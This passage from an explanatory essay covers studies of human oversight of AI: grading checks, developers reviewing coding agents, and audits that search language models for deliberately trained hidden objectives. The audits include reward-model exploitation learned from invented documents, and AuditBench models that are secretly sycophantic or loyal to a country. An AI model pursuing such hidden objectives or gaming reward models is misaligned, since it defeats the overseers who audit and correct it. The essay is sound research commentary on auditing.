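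In another study from the same research group, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's grading of students' work for errors. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each.

Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they chose where to look, for example by using what they had learned about the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find points it shouldn't have awarded. Their requests included insight into how the AI made decisions and a clear account of their own responsibilities.

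This was a workshop for designing better software, and Faas and colleagues did not compare how many errors people caught with and without understanding. The workshop does suggest how understanding could help when there is too much to check. Suppose the system wrongly grades eight of the 82 answers, and six of those are correct answers in unusual wording. A checker who has time to read 20 answers chosen at random will find about two of the errors. Another checker knows that the system relies on the wording of the model answer and that only 15 students departed from it. That checker can read those 15 answers and find six of the errors.

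### Developers who oversee software agents

Programmers who use AI agents have an unusual advantage as overseers, because they can read everything the agent produces and many of them could have written it themselves. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of these agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of the users worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

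The developers started overseeing the agent before it began work, by writing standing instructions, blocking dangerous actions such as deleting files, agreeing on a plan with it and dividing the work into small tasks. They rarely watched it while it worked. Afterwards they reviewed the results, and many found this hard. One said that code he hadn't written took much longer to review, like reading somebody else's handwriting. Another spent a long time figuring out how to change a font size. When an agent corrected one mistake, developers often felt they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else.

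Some still read every line. One developer did so because colleagues would ask him how his code would fit with theirs, and he had to be able to answer. These are what-if questions, and he took an understanding of the code to be part of his job. Others relied on substitutes:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They accepted code that passed its tests. One participant thought that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all.
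- They skimmed the code, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram that they had asked the agent to draw.
- With an unfamiliar programming language or library, they tended to trust the agent. One person gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these methods as necessary adaptations to the amount of code, not as laziness. Each can still fail in a way that someone who understands the code is more likely to anticipate. Suppose a shop wants to give a 10 percent discount on orders of $100 or more, and the tests cover orders of $50 and $150. Code that starts the discount at $120 passes both. A developer who has seen the 120 in the code knows to try a $110 order, while one who has seen only the test results has no reason to. A plan to "apply the discount to large orders" would not reveal the mistake either.

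The interviews don't show how often such mistakes got through, because the researchers didn't compare the developers' accounts with the quality of their code. The participants were enthusiastic users at well-funded companies, and most of their tasks were small. Agents that work for days on larger tasks would leave much more to review, and developers might find it harder to skip monitoring them as they work.

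### Auditors looking for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes what is probably the best-known test of AI auditors. Anthropic's researchers trained a language model to have a flaw, then asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was.

The flaw concerned *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the language model on invented documents describing mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. The model also began to exploit others that it had seen only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models would score highly.

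| | Access | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | The model's parameters and training data | Yes |
| One team | Only the model's answers to their questions | No |

Between them, the successful teams examined the model's internal features with sparse autoencoders, used prompts designed to bring out odd behaviour, and searched the training data. The contest can't show which of these methods explains their success, because the unsuccessful team lacked both the parameters and the data. Only one team failed, and it might have failed for some other reason.

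The training data was an unusually helpful clue because it contained documents that described the supposed mistakes of reward models in plain English. A team that found them would know a good deal about the flaw without learning how any part of the network worked. An interpretability tool could help in a similar way by pointing to a feature connected with reward models, which would tell the team what to search for. This kind of investigation is useful, but it requires far less than an understanding of how the network's parts depend on one another.

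To separate the two, researchers would need at least two more groups of teams, one with the parameters but no training data and one with the data but no parameters. They would also need to ask the teams a harder question than what the model's objective was. A team that understood the flaw should be able to predict how the model would respond to a new kind of request, or which change to its training would have prevented the problem.

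Later tests have used AI agents as auditors, which lets researchers repeat an audit many times. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an agent working alone identified the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

AuditBench, which researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere released in 2026, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Some models, for example, defer to users too readily, and others are secretly loyal to a particular country. None reveals its hidden behaviour when asked directly. An auditing agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used another AI model to generate varied prompts. Some tools that produced good evidence when researchers tested them separately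 did not help the agent reach the right conclusion. Like the people who learned the principles of PLANT, the agent may have had relevant information it could not use.

A human expert might make better use of the same tools, so AuditBench doesn't settle how much interpretability can help people. It does give a reason for some caution about the success of the three human teams, because models that learned their hidden behaviour from documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples of the behaviour. The model in Anthropic's original contest had learned about its objective partly from documents, so it may have been relatively easy to audit.
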